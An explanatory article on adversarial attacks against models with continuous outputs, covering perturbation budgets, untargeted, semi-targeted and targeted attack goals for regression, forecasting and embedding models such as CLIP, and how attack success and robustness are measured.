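# Adversarial attacks on models with continuous outputs: how attack goals are defined and how robustness is measured

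## What changes when a model outputs numbers instead of labels?

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a machine learning model's input, meant to change its output. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed list of classes. An image classifier might label a photo "school bus", and the attack succeeds if a slightly altered copy gets a different label. Many other models output numbers. Driving models output steering angles, forecasting models output expected wind power, and image search relies on models that turn each picture into a vector. The techniques for attacking classifiers mostly work on these models too, but success has to be defined differently because there is no label to change.

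### Attacks on classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input altered in this way, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest alteration that would produce a wrong label of their choice. In one set of examples, a network called AlexNet labels every altered image "ostrich", although a human can hardly tell the altered images from the originals. Random noise is far less effective. On images of handwritten digits, the classifier still got 51% right after they added noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable. The alterations they found by searching were about sixteen times weaker and reduced accuracy to zero.

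Write $x$ for the original input, $\delta$ for the alteration (the perturbation) and $x' = x + \delta$ for the adversarial example. An attacker with no limits could simply swap the bus photo for a photo of an ostrich, and nobody would blame the classifier for the new label. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change that the attacker may make, usually as a bound on a norm: $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. A norm measures the size of a vector, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use:

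- $L_0$ counts how many entries change at all (for an image, how many pixels).
- $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line length.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single entry.

The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make. Take a grey-scale image with 10,000 pixels, each on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Brightening every pixel by 0.01 gives an $L_2$ norm of 1, and so does turning one black pixel white. Under $L_\infty$, the brightening has size 0.01 and the white pixel has size 1, so a budget of 0.05 allows the first change but not the second. Carlini and Wagner do not consider any of these norms a perfect measure of what people notice. Outside images, a budget can have a physical meaning. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker change the wind speeds that go into a forecast by at most about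 0.5 metres per second.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the victim model (the model under attack), including its parameters, and can compute how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's inner workings and can at most send inputs and see the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the terms this way and calls everything in between "gray-box". *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead counts attacks that query the model as gray-box and reserves "black-box" for attackers who get no information from the victim model. White-box access is a very strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to find out how robust a model is in the worst case.

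Let $C(x)$ be the label that a classifier assigns to $x$, and $C^*(x)$ the correct label. Carlini and Wagner define the two standard goals. A targeted attack succeeds if $C(x') = t$, where $t$ is a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. An untargeted attack succeeds if $x'$ gets any wrong label, that is, if $C(x') \neq C^*(x)$. The untargeted attack is the weaker of the two because every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one.

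Neither definition includes a distance or a threshold on the output, because the classifier already has a threshold built in. A classifier computes a real-valued score for every class, and almost any change to the input shifts these scores a little. The label is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary consists of the inputs for which two classes tie for the highest score. An untargeted attack on a correctly classified input succeeds when it moves the input across this boundary into the region of any other class, while a targeted attack must move it into the region of class $t$.

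Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, work out how large a budget this takes. Let the margin $m(x)$ be the score of the current class minus the highest score among the other classes. The label stays the same while the margin is positive and flips once it drops below zero. If the margin is roughly linear near $x$, a perturbation within the budget can lower it by at most $\epsilon \|\nabla m(x)\|_q$. Here $\nabla m(x)$ is the gradient, the list of the margin's sensitivities to each input entry, and $q = p/(p-1)$, which means $q = 1$ for an $L_\infty$ budget. So the attack has no chance unless

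$$\epsilon \;\ge\; \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|_q}.$$

If a classifier has a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 10, an attack with a budget below 0.2 can change its scores but not its label. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also relates the effect of an attack to the decision boundary. It shows that a classifier's excess error under attack is comparable to its ordinary excess error plus a term for the susceptibility of its boundary.

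### Three kinds of continuous output

The simplest output is a single number, such as a steering angle. An attack can shift it only left or right, and the result can be compared with a true value, such as the angle at which a human driver held the wheel. *UniAda* (2026) describes an attack that perturbs camera images to shift the steering angle and acceleration a driving model predicts, and reports the shifts in degrees and kilometres per hour.

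A forecast is a vector, and the wind power models that Heinrich and colleagues attack output eight numbers, one for each of the next eight hours. This gives the attacker more options, such as raising the whole curve, flattening it, or making the forecast badly wrong for a single hour. The true values are the power that the turbines go on to generate. Researchers who work with historical data know these values, but an attacker who tampers with a live forecast does not, because the hours have not passed yet.

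An encoder is a model that maps an input, such as an image or a text, to a vector called an embedding. An embedding has no true value, and people don't interpret its individual numbers. Similar inputs have embeddings that are close together, so a program can compare vectors to check whether two photos show the same person or to find pictures that match a search phrase. CLIP, a widely used model from OpenAI, has one encoder for images and one for text. Both map into the same space, so the embedding of a photo of a dog should be close to the embedding of the words "a photo of a dog".

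There are two usual ways to compare embeddings $u$ and $v$. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance $\|u - v\|_2$. Cosine similarity, which *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses to compare CLIP's image and text embeddings, is

$$\mathrm{sim}(u, v) = \frac{\langle u, v \rangle}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

where $\langle u, v \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, and their lengths make no difference. The two measures can disagree. Compare $(1, 0)$ with $(3, 0)$ and with $(0, 1)$. By Euclidean distance $(0, 1)$ is the closer one, at about 1.4 against 2. By cosine similarity $(3, 0)$ is a perfect match and $(0, 1)$ has nothing in common with the original. If all vectors have length 1, as in many systems, the disagreement disappears,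 because then $\|u - v\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}(u, v)$.

An input has no single correct embedding. Rotating every embedding in a system the same way changes the numbers but preserves all distances and cosine similarities, so the system works exactly as before. An attacker who wants to do damage therefore has to measure it against something other than a correct answer. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), a paper on defending CLIP, includes a "label-free" attack that tries to minimize the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the altered and unaltered images.

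### Reference point, distance and tolerance

Nearly every perturbation changes the output of a model that predicts continuous values. Even a speck of dust on the lens moves a steering model's predicted angle by some fraction of a degree, so a changed output alone is almost no evidence that an attack succeeded. A classifier's scores also shift this easily, but its label changes only when a different score becomes the highest. For continuous outputs, a definition of attack success therefore has to specify a reference value, a way to measure the deviation from it, and how large that deviation must be.

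An attack's effect can be measured from one of two reference points: the true value or the clean output, which is the model's output for the unmodified input. The choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the correct steering angle is 2.5 degrees, the model outputs 2.0 for the clean image, and the attack moves the output to 2.4. The attack shifted the model's output by 0.4 degrees, but it also reduced the error from 0.5 to 0.1. Often the true value is missing, so only the clean output can be used. Balda and colleagues face this problem with a model that adds colour to grey-scale photos, where the real colours are generally unknown. They treat the clean output as approximately true, which is reasonable as long as the model performs well on unmodified inputs.

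When a model outputs several numbers rather than one, the choice of distance can change which attack counts as worse. For example, one attack might shift a single hour of an eight-hour forecast by 20 percentage points, while another shifts all eight hours by 6 points each. The average absolute error is 2.5 points for the first attack and 6 for the second, so the second looks worse. The root mean square error, which weighs large errors more heavily, is about 7.1 for the first and 6 for the second, so the ranking reverses. A grid operator might care about either measure.

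Then there is the tolerance, the size of output change that the user of the model regards as harmless. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) puts all three choices into one condition for attacks on regression models (models that predict continuous values). An attack must satisfy

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \ge \theta,$$

where $f(x)$ is the clean output, the norm is the distance and $\theta$ is the minimum deviation that counts. In a driving simulation the car drifts somewhat even without an attacker, so *ReasonBreak* (2026), which tests driving models in simulation, subtracts the drift that occurs anyway before it applies a threshold.

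In the earlier calculation, $\theta$ takes the place of the margin. For a model with a single output that is roughly linear near $x$, the attacker needs a budget of at least $\theta / \|\nabla f(x)\|_q$. A classifier's margin follows from the trained model, but a person has to choose $\theta$. The same steering model under the same attack will look fragile if $\theta$ is a tenth of a degree and robust if it is ten degrees, and at a tolerance of zero practically every attack succeeds.

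### How the early regression papers put it

Balda and colleagues write, "There is no natural margin in regression tasks." They see this as making the attacker's job simpler in one respect. Changing a classifier's scores as much as possible may move the input away from the decision boundary and leave the label unchanged. Against a regression model, the attacker can just maximise the change in the output. Any change is some progress, but success becomes a matter of degree.

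In *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, Nguyen and Raff (2018) proposed that adversarial attacks may be a symptom of numerical instability. A computation is numerically unstable if a tiny change in its input can produce a large change in its result. On this view, a network is vulnerable because training has produced an unstable function, and the remedy is to train for stability. A stable function satisfies $|f(x) - f(x + \delta)| \le \tau$ for every small $\delta$ and some threshold $\tau$.

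Nguyen and Raff also explain why stability cannot mean the same thing for regression models as it does for classifiers. A small perturbation should leave a good classifier's output unchanged, but it should change a good regression model's output a little, because the right answer itself changes. For example, a house with slightly more floor space should have a slightly higher predicted price. A model that outputs the same number for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. Ideally, the model's output would change no more than the true answer does, but the true function is unknown. In their own experiments, Nguyen and Raff assume that the perturbation does not change the true answer, and admit that this is not strictly true. Heinrich and colleagues could use physics to set a limit. From the power curve of a common turbine, they calculated that a change of 0.5 metres per second in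 wind speed should never alter the generated power by more than 10% of the turbine's rated output. If a perturbation of that size changes a forecast by much more than this, the difference in wind speed cannot explain it.

The instability view is useful for thinking about how far an output can move, but it does not set $\tau$, so it still requires a tolerance. It also does not account for the direction of the change. An energy trader who profits from forecasts that run 5% too high may be satisfied with a shift that an engineer would attribute to ordinary error, as long as it is always upwards.

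Researchers were slow to agree on definitions. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) still wrote that regression had no formal definition of an adversarial attack. They repeated the point about missing margins and therefore considered only untargeted attacks, in which the attacker looks for the largest possible error within the budget. By then, Heinrich and colleagues had already argued that the classification categories cannot simply be transferred to regression, and had added a third category between untargeted and targeted attacks.

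## How are the three attack goals defined for real-valued outputs?

Heinrich and colleagues place a third category, the semi-targeted attack, between untargeted and targeted attacks. In a semi-targeted attack, the attacker wants the output to meet certain conditions but does not care about its exact value. They write each of the three goals as an optimisation problem. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input, $y$ the true value, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of perturbations that the budget allows, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss function that measures how far apart two outputs are, for instance by their squared difference.

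### Three optimisation problems

An untargeted attacker makes the prediction as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

This attacker controls neither the direction nor the size of the error. Heinrich and colleagues consider this a practical weakness because the result may be unrealistic enough for somebody to notice. If a wind power forecast drops from 80% of capacity to zero on a day of steady wind, a grid operator will probably check the data.

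A semi-targeted attacker solves the same problem, but only accepts outputs that satisfy some constraints:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i\big(f(x+\delta)\big) \le 0, \quad D_j\big(f(x+\delta)\big) = 0.$$

The attacker can impose any number of constraints of either type. An inequality constraint such as $C(z) = z - 0.7 \le 0$ keeps a one-number output $z$ at or below 0.7. An equality constraint fixes some feature of the output exactly, such as the total energy over an eight-hour forecast. Heinrich and colleagues use only inequalities in their experiments, with a lower and an upper bound for every hour. In their illustration, the whole forecast has to lie between 0.5 and 0.7. They also count an attack as semi-targeted when it pushes the forecast as far as possible in one direction. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load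 Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, a 2019 paper on forecasts of electricity demand, gives an example in which the attacker maximises the errors in a chosen direction.

A targeted attacker picks a value $y_{\text{adv}}$ and brings the output as close to it as possible:

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{adv}}\big).$$

The true value $y$ does not appear in this formula. A targeted attacker does not need to know it.

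Take a forecast for a single hour, expressed as a share of a wind farm's capacity. The farm will actually generate 0.44, and the model's clean output is 0.40. Suppose the allowed perturbations can produce every output from 0.25 to 0.60 and nothing else. This interval is the reachable set. (For a continuous model with one output and a norm budget, the reachable set never has gaps, because the attacker can change one perturbation gradually into another.)

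- The untargeted attacker goes to 0.25, for an error of 0.19. The other end of the interval would give an error of only 0.16.
- A semi-targeted attacker who wants the forecast between 0.50 and 0.55 goes to 0.55, the point of that band farthest from the truth.
- A targeted attacker who wants 0.70 gets to 0.60 and is left with a residual of 0.10.

The last attacker's problem has a solution even when the target is out of reach, because some reachable output is always closest to it. A semi-targeted problem may have no solution. For example, if the band ran from 0.65 to 0.75, no allowed perturbation would bring the output inside it. Heinrich and colleagues avoid this by penalising outputs outside the band instead of forbidding them.

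### Truth or clean output as the reference point

The untargeted attacker in the example measured damage from the true value and pushed the output to 0.25. If damage is measured from the clean output of 0.40 instead, the attacker pushes the output to 0.60, because the high end of the interval is 0.20 away and the low end is 0.15 away. The first attack makes the operator expect too little wind power and the second too much, although the model, input and budget are the same.

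With a single output, the untargeted attacker moves the output to whichever end of the reachable set is farther from the reference point. This is the lower end if the reference point is above the midpoint, here 0.425, and the upper end if it is below. The truth is just above the midpoint and the clean output is just below it, so switching the reference point from one to the other reverses the direction of the attack, even though they differ by only 0.04.

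Balda and colleagues, who replaced the unknown truth with the clean output, show what this replacement does to the mathematics. Suppose that the model is roughly linear near $x$, so that a perturbation $\delta$ moves the output by $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of sensitivities of each output to each input. The squared error under attack is then

$$\|f(x) - y\|^2 \;+\; 2\,\big(f(x)-y\big)^{\!\top} J\delta \;+\; \|J\delta\|^2 .$$

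The middle term increases the damage when the attacker pushes the output further in the direction of the model's existing error. The model in the example forecasts too little, so pushing the forecast down does more damage than pushing it up by the same amount. If the attacker treats the clean output as the truth, then $f(x) - y = 0$ and only the last term remains. It has the same value for $\delta$ and $-\delta$, so both directions do equal damage. When the ordinary error is tiny compared with the shift an attacker can cause, the two reference points give nearly the same damage, although the attack may still go in a different direction.

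Classification has a similar ambiguity, which usually does no harm. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature. All of them compare the label of the altered input with some other label:

- the classifier's label for the original input ("prediction change"),
- the true label of the original input ("corrupted instance"),
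- the true label of the altered input ("error region").

The three definitions agree if the classifier labeled the original input correctly and the alteration does not change the true label. Both assumptions are reasonable for photos with imperceptible changes. Diochnos and colleagues study a simple learning problem in which the assumptions fail and the definitions give significantly different estimates of robustness. They recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees the classifier's answer for the altered input is wrong.

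For real-valued outputs, both assumptions almost always fail, because a forecast is rarely exactly right and the true value usually shifts a little with the input. So there are three reference points here too, and which of the two true values to use depends on what the attacker alters. Tampering with the wind data does not change the wind, so the turbines still generate 0.44 and the original true value is the right standard. If the attacker alters the thing itself, as when the house in the earlier example gains floor space, the prediction should be compared with the new true price.

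Papers sometimes define the attack goal relative to one reference point and measure success relative to another. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2019) attacks models that estimate a driver's drowsiness or a person's reaction time from EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. It states the goal as raising the output to at least $y + t$, where $y$ is the true value and $t$ is a shift chosen in advance, but its algorithms and success rate use $g(x) + t$, where $g(x)$ is the clean output. In the wind example with $t = 0.1$, the stated goal requires an output of at least 0.54 and the success rate requires only 0.50, so an output of 0.52 would count as a success despite missing the stated goal.

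Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, leave the reference open on purpose. They test large forecasting models that work on new data without further training, and they cover all their attacks with one formula:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \sigma \cdot \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, r\big), \qquad \sigma \in \{+1, -1\}.$$

The attacker moves the model's output away from a reference $r$ when $\sigma = +1$ and towards it when $\sigma = -1$. The reference can be the true value, the clean output (the model's output on the unperturbed input) or the attacker's target. Untargeted attacks use the clean output as $r$.

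### Goals as regions

The optimisation problems do not say when an attack has succeeded. For that, each goal needs a goal region, the set of outputs that count as success. An attack within the budget can succeed exactly when the reachable set and the goal region have at least one output in common. With reference point $r$, threshold $\theta$, target $y_{\text{adv}}$ and tolerance $\kappa$ around the target, the regions are:

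$$\begin{aligned}
\text{untargeted:} \quad & \{z : \|z - r\| \ge \theta\} \\
\text{semi-targeted:} \quad & \{z : C_i(z) \le 0 \text{ and } D_j(z) = 0 \text{ for all } i, j\} \\
\text{targeted:} \quad & \{z : \|z - y_{\text{adv}}\| \le \kappa\}
\end{aligned}$$

The untargeted region is everything outside a ball of radius $\theta$ around the reference point $r$. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* uses this condition, with the clean steering angle as $r$. When the output is a single number, the region has two pieces. If $r = 0.44$ and $\theta = 0.15$, the attacker succeeds with any output that is at most 0.29 or at least 0.59, and the reachable set in the example overlaps both pieces.

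Meng and colleagues keep only one of these pieces as their goal, an output of at least $r + t$, and mention that the attack works just as well downwards. A downward shift would be the dangerous one for a drowsy driver, since the system might then fail to suggest a break. The goal is semi-targeted because a one-sided condition is an inequality constraint on the output.

The targeted region is a small ball around the target, because requiring the output to match a real number exactly is usually too strict. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (2020) starts from the targeted attack on a classifier, where the label must equal the target, and replaces the equality with a distance between real numbers. The models in that paper output a probability distribution over future values, so the attacker also has to choose which statistic of the distribution should come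 close to the target.

*Adversarial Interaction Attack* (Koren, Ke and colleagues, 2021) gives the ball an explicit radius, $\kappa$. Its models take the skeleton movements of one person and predict how a second person or a robot should move in response. In one case, slight changes to a handshake cause the model to respond with a punch. The attack succeeds if the distances between the predicted and target skeletons, summed over all frames, are less than $\kappa$. A punch can be recognisable without exactly matching the target punch, so Koren and colleagues used an informal survey of users to help set $\kappa$.

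Two attackers with the same goal region can still end up at different outputs, depending on what they optimise. For the fog attack, the quantity to minimise is

$$\theta - \|f(x') - f(x)\| .$$

Since $\theta$ is a constant, it does not affect which $x'$ is best. As in the objective of Balda and colleagues, a larger shift always scores better, and the threshold only determines afterwards whether the attack counts as successful. Meng and colleagues instead minimise $\max\{g(x) + t - g(x'),\, 0\}$, which is zero once the output has risen by $t$, so a larger rise does not improve the score. One of their two attacks also searches for the smallest perturbation that achieves the shift. With $t = 0.2$, it raised a neural network's average drowsiness estimate from 0.372 to 0.572, almost exactly the required amount.

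### How constraints turn into a target

An attacker can make a semi-targeted goal as narrow as they like. If the lower and upper bounds are equal for every output, only one point is acceptable, so the goal is equivalent to a targeted one.

Even before the bounds meet, semi-targeted and targeted goals can describe the same region. The band from 0.50 to 0.55 contains exactly the outputs within 0.025 of 0.525. The same holds for forecasts that cover many hours. If the lower and upper bounds are the same distance from a target curve at every hour, they form a ball around that curve in the $L_\infty$ norm. The two attackers differ in which output they prefer within the region. The semi-targeted attacker aims for 0.55 to do the most damage, while the targeted attacker aims for 0.525.

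Equality constraints narrow the goal differently, by reducing the attacker's degrees of freedom. An eight-hour forecast consists of eight numbers. If the attacker fixes their total, seven of them can still vary freely. Each further independent linear equation removes one more degree of freedom. Eight such equations leave only one possible forecast, so maximising the loss no longer affects the choice.

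Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, attacks a model that forecasts stock prices for the next 20 days. His goals are near the loose end of this scale because the attacker chooses only whether the forecast should rise, fall or stay flat. One version measures this by the slope between the first and last forecast days. A flat forecast then requires these two prices to be equal, which is a single constraint on 20 prices. For a rising or falling forecast, the attacker minimises a function that keeps decreasing as the slope gets steeper in the chosen direction, so there is no target value. A second version uses the slope of the line of best fit through all 20 days. This changes the overall trend, whereas the first version leaves the middle days largely untouched.

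### One attack under several names

Luszczynski calls these attacks targeted, as do most researchers who specify only the direction in which the output should change. *UniAda* defines a targeted attack as one that leads to a specified output, and gives "bigger/smaller predicted values" as the example for regression. It describes a non-targeted attack as one that can produce any output that differs from the original. Taken literally, this would make nearly every perturbation of a driving model's input a success, although the paper also states that attacks on regression models normally have to exceed a threshold.

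| Source | What the attacker wants | Name in the source | Category by goal region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | An output at least $t$ higher | Target attack | Semi-targeted |
| *UniAda* | A larger or smaller steering angle | Targeted | Semi-targeted |
| Luszczynski | A rising, falling or flat forecast | Targeted | Semi-targeted |
| Koren and colleagues | Movements close to a given sequence | Targeted | Targeted |
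| Zhang and colleagues | A forecast close to a given curve | Targeted | Targeted |

Koren and colleagues object that the method of Meng and colleagues guarantees only a certain distance from the clean output and does not limit how large or small the output can become. They therefore present their own attack as the first on sequence regression that is targeted in the strict sense.

The label "targeted" can be misleading. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* presents a "targeted" attack framework but summarises its effect as a loss of forecasting accuracy. That is how one would measure an untargeted attack, and it does not show whether the forecasts came close to any target.

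Some of the confusion over the word "targeted" predates research on regression. *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, traces an earlier usage from computer security, in which a targeted attack concerns a particular input, such as one malicious file that has to get past a filter. Many security systems only distinguish harmful from harmless, so the desired output was obvious and didn't need a name. Once image classifiers had a thousand classes, the desired output was no longer obvious, and "targeted" came to refer to that output instead.

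### When targeted success is not untargeted success

For classifiers, a successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, because an input given the chosen wrong label is misclassified. The smallest perturbation that achieves a targeted goal is therefore at least as large as the smallest that achieves an untargeted one. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that targeted attacks typically need larger perturbations. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the two goals are the same when there are only two classes, because there is only one wrong label.

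Classification also has semi-targeted goals, which fall between untargeted and targeted ones. An attacker might want a stop sign to get the label of any speed-limit sign. Li and colleagues mention a goal from earlier research in which the attacker pushes the correct label out of the $k$ labels with the highest scores. That would matter for a program that shows its user the five best guesses. For $k = 1$ this is the ordinary untargeted attack, and the goal gets harder as $k$ grows, but it never specifies which labels should take the top places. Classification mostly didn't need a name for semi-targeted goals because the list of labels already made two goals obvious, any wrong label or one chosen label.

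For real-valued outputs, the regions nest only under a condition. The targeted region is a ball of radius $\kappa$ around $y_{\text{adv}}$, and the untargeted region starts at distance $\theta$ from the reference point $r$. The ball lies entirely inside the untargeted region exactly when

$$\|y_{\text{adv}} - r\| \;\ge\; \theta + \kappa .$$

Suppose the reference point is the true value, 0.44, with $\theta = 0.10$ and $\kappa = 0.02$. A target of 0.60 satisfies the condition, so an attacker who hits it also achieves the untargeted goal. If the target is 0.50, which does not satisfy the condition, an attacker who moves the forecast to exactly 0.50 achieves the targeted goal but fails at the untargeted one, because the forecast is off by only 0.06. Hitting a target of 0.44 would even make the forecast more accurate.

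Semi-targeted goals need the same check. Every output in the band from 0.50 to 0.55 is at least 0.06 from the truth and at least 0.10 from the clean output. With $\theta = 0.10$, the band therefore lies inside the untargeted region if we measure damage from the clean output, but not if we measure it from the truth.

Attackers can have good reasons to choose goals that do not nest. Heinrich and colleagues give the example of an attacker who limits how much a forecast degrades to avoid suspicion. If the operator investigates every error above 0.10, this attacker may want an error of at most 0.09. This goal region shares no outputs with an untargeted region that starts at 0.10, so an attack cannot achieve both goals.

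For classifiers, it is safe to assume that targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, but for regression models it depends on the target. Moving a forecast from 0.40 to a target of 0.42, for example, will usually take a smaller perturbation than pushing it 0.15 away from the true value.

If the reference point and the budget are the same, no attacker does more damage than the untargeted one, who searches the whole reachable set for the largest error. In the wind example, the errors measured from the truth are 0.19 for the untargeted attack, 0.16 for the targeted attack (with a target of 0.70) and 0.11 for the semi-targeted attack (with a band). The targeted attack missed its target but still did more damage than the semi-targeted attack, which fully succeeded, so a more specific goal is not necessarily less harmful.

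### Is regression limited to untargeted attacks?

Yu and colleagues considered only untargeted attacks because regression has no natural margins. It does lack them, but that doesn't justify excluding targeted attacks. The missing margin is a bigger problem for untargeted attacks, which need both a reference point and a threshold to define success. A targeted attack supplies its own reference value, so it doesn't require knowing the true output, though it still needs a tolerance around the target.

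Attacks with goals other than the largest possible error had already appeared for EEG models, probabilistic forecasts, skeleton sequences and wind power before Yu and colleagues' paper. They probably limited themselves to untargeted attacks because they wanted to compare training methods by the error that remains under attack, and an untargeted attack is the natural test for that.

A better explanation for the focus on untargeted attacks, from Koren and colleagues, is that targets are harder to specify. An attacker can pick a classifier's target label from a list, but a regression model has infinitely many possible outputs, and for a 20-day forecast the attacker has to choose 20 plausible numbers. Luszczynski considers it unrealistic to do this for every new input. Shifting the whole forecast by a fixed margin would be easy, but he argues that a trader would gain little from it because the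 trend stays the same. He therefore has the attacker specify only the desired trend.

Zhang and colleagues get around the difficulty by computing the target from the clean forecast $\hat{x}_\tau$ at each future step $\tau$:

$$y_\tau = a \cdot \hat{x}_\tau + c(\tau).$$

A positive factor $a$ stretches or shrinks the curve, and a negative one flips it. A term $c(\tau)$ that grows steadily adds a drift, and one that is zero except at a few steps changes the forecast only there. The attacker sets one or two numbers and gets a complete target curve that still resembles a plausible forecast. An attacker who wants a rising trend can use either a drift target or Luszczynski's objective. A rise steeper than the computed curve counts as a miss with a drift target, as any deviation does, but as an improvement under Luszczynski's objective.

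The three-way division has not become standard. Zhang and colleagues and *UniAda* distinguish only untargeted and targeted attacks. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a systematic review of 61 attacks on models for tabular data, does the same. It lists 38 attacks as untargeted only, 14 as targeted only and 9 as either. All but three of the 61 address classification. According to the review, these attacks could in principle be adapted to regression by changing the objective, but the theory and evaluation methods for this are still missing. Newer forecasting attacks often use only the simplest goal. In *INTARG* (2026), an attack on models that forecast from a continuous stream of data, the attacker waits until the model is confident and then maximises the forecasting error.

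## What do the three goals mean when the output is an embedding?

An embedding has no true value and its coordinates have no fixed meaning, so an attacker cannot aim for "too high" or "too low" as with a forecast. The harm occurs when another program compares the embedding with other vectors or feeds it into a classifier, for example to unlock a phone or rank search results. Researchers call such a use a downstream task, and the attacker often doesn't know which downstream tasks an encoder will serve.

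### The same shift can be harmless or harmful

Suppose two programs each compute a score $w^\top z$ from an embedding $z$ and accept the input if the score is above 0.5. The first uses the weights $w = (1, 0)$ and the second uses $w = (0, 1)$. Both accept the clean embedding, $(0.6, 0.8)$. An attack that moves the embedding to $(0.6, -0.8)$ makes the second program reject the input, but the first still computes 0.6 and accepts it. Moving the clean embedding to $(0.45, 0.89)$ instead is a shift only about a ninth as long, but it makes the first program reject the input while the second still accepts it. We can therefore infer little about the damage from the size of the shift unless we know the weights.

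Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, add that no particular distance is obviously "too far" for an embedding to move. Encoders pack some regions more densely than others, so a shift that passes no other image in one region may pass hundreds in another. One alternative to a fixed distance is to check whether the altered image's embedding is closer to a different image's embedding than to the original's.

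### Reference points and targets

An attacker can push an embedding away from a reference point or pull it towards a target. There are four natural choices for either:

- the clean embedding of the same input,
- the embedding of another input,
- the embedding of a text, if the encoder shares its space with a text encoder as CLIP's does,
- an average over a class, such as all photos of one person or several descriptions of one animal.

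The clean embedding only makes sense as a reference point to move away from, since an attacker gains nothing by staying close to it. The others can serve as either a reference point or a target to move toward.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, a paper on defending CLIP, list three goals side by side. Let $f$ be the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder and $t_y$ the caption for the correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". Within the perturbation budget, the attacker solves one of these problems:

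$$\begin{aligned}
\text{label-free:} \quad & \min_{\delta} \; \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big) \\
\text{cross-modal:} \quad & \min_{\delta} \; \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(t_y)\big) \\
\text{targeted:} \quad & \min_{\delta} \; -\log p\big(y_{\text{adv}} \mid x+\delta\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The label-free and cross-modal goals are both untargeted and differ only in their reference point. In the targeted goal, $p$ is the probability that CLIP gives to a wrong label the attacker chooses. CLIP compares the image with one caption per label and converts the similarities into probabilities that sum to 1. *Backdoor as Probe* uses the same three goals, written as maximisation problems.

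On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, undefended CLIP labels 63.9% of images correctly. Nie and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. Accuracy fell to 0.0% under the cross-modal and targeted attacks and to 0.1% under the label-free attack. The label-free attacker uses no labels or captions but does practically the same damage, probably because an embedding surrounded by 1,000 captions can't move far without getting closer to a wrong one. (Accuracy only shows that the labels were wrong. It does not show how often the targeted attack produced the label it wanted.)

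The label-free goal can do more damage than an attack on the task itself. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that answers questions about videos with sound. They trained a single audio perturbation to make the audio embeddings as dissimilar as possible from the clean ones. On one benchmark, it turned 89% of the model's correct answers wrong, whereas a perturbation trained to make the correct answer less likely did so for only 10%. On questions about musical performances, the label-free perturbation did so for only 13%, but the rate rose to 89% when it was trained on the music clips instead. The 13% was therefore probably low because the perturbation transferred poorly to music, not because the model can still answer music questions when the embeddings shift.

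The cross-modal goal has a weakness that Balda and colleagues pointed out for classifiers in general: a large change in the scores need not change the label. Say an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the dog caption and 0.25 to the cat caption. If an attack lowers these to 0.20 and 0.15, it has made progress on its objective, but CLIP still answers "dog". The targeted objective avoids this because it involves the similarities to all captions. CLIP outputs the label $y_{\text{adv}}$ when

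$$\big\langle z,\; g(t_{y_{\text{adv}}}) - g(t_j) \big\rangle > 0 \quad \text{for every other label } j,$$

where all text embeddings have length 1. With 1,000 labels these are 999 inequality constraints on the embedding $z$, and many embeddings satisfy them all. So an attack can be targeted with respect to the label and semi-targeted with respect to the embedding.

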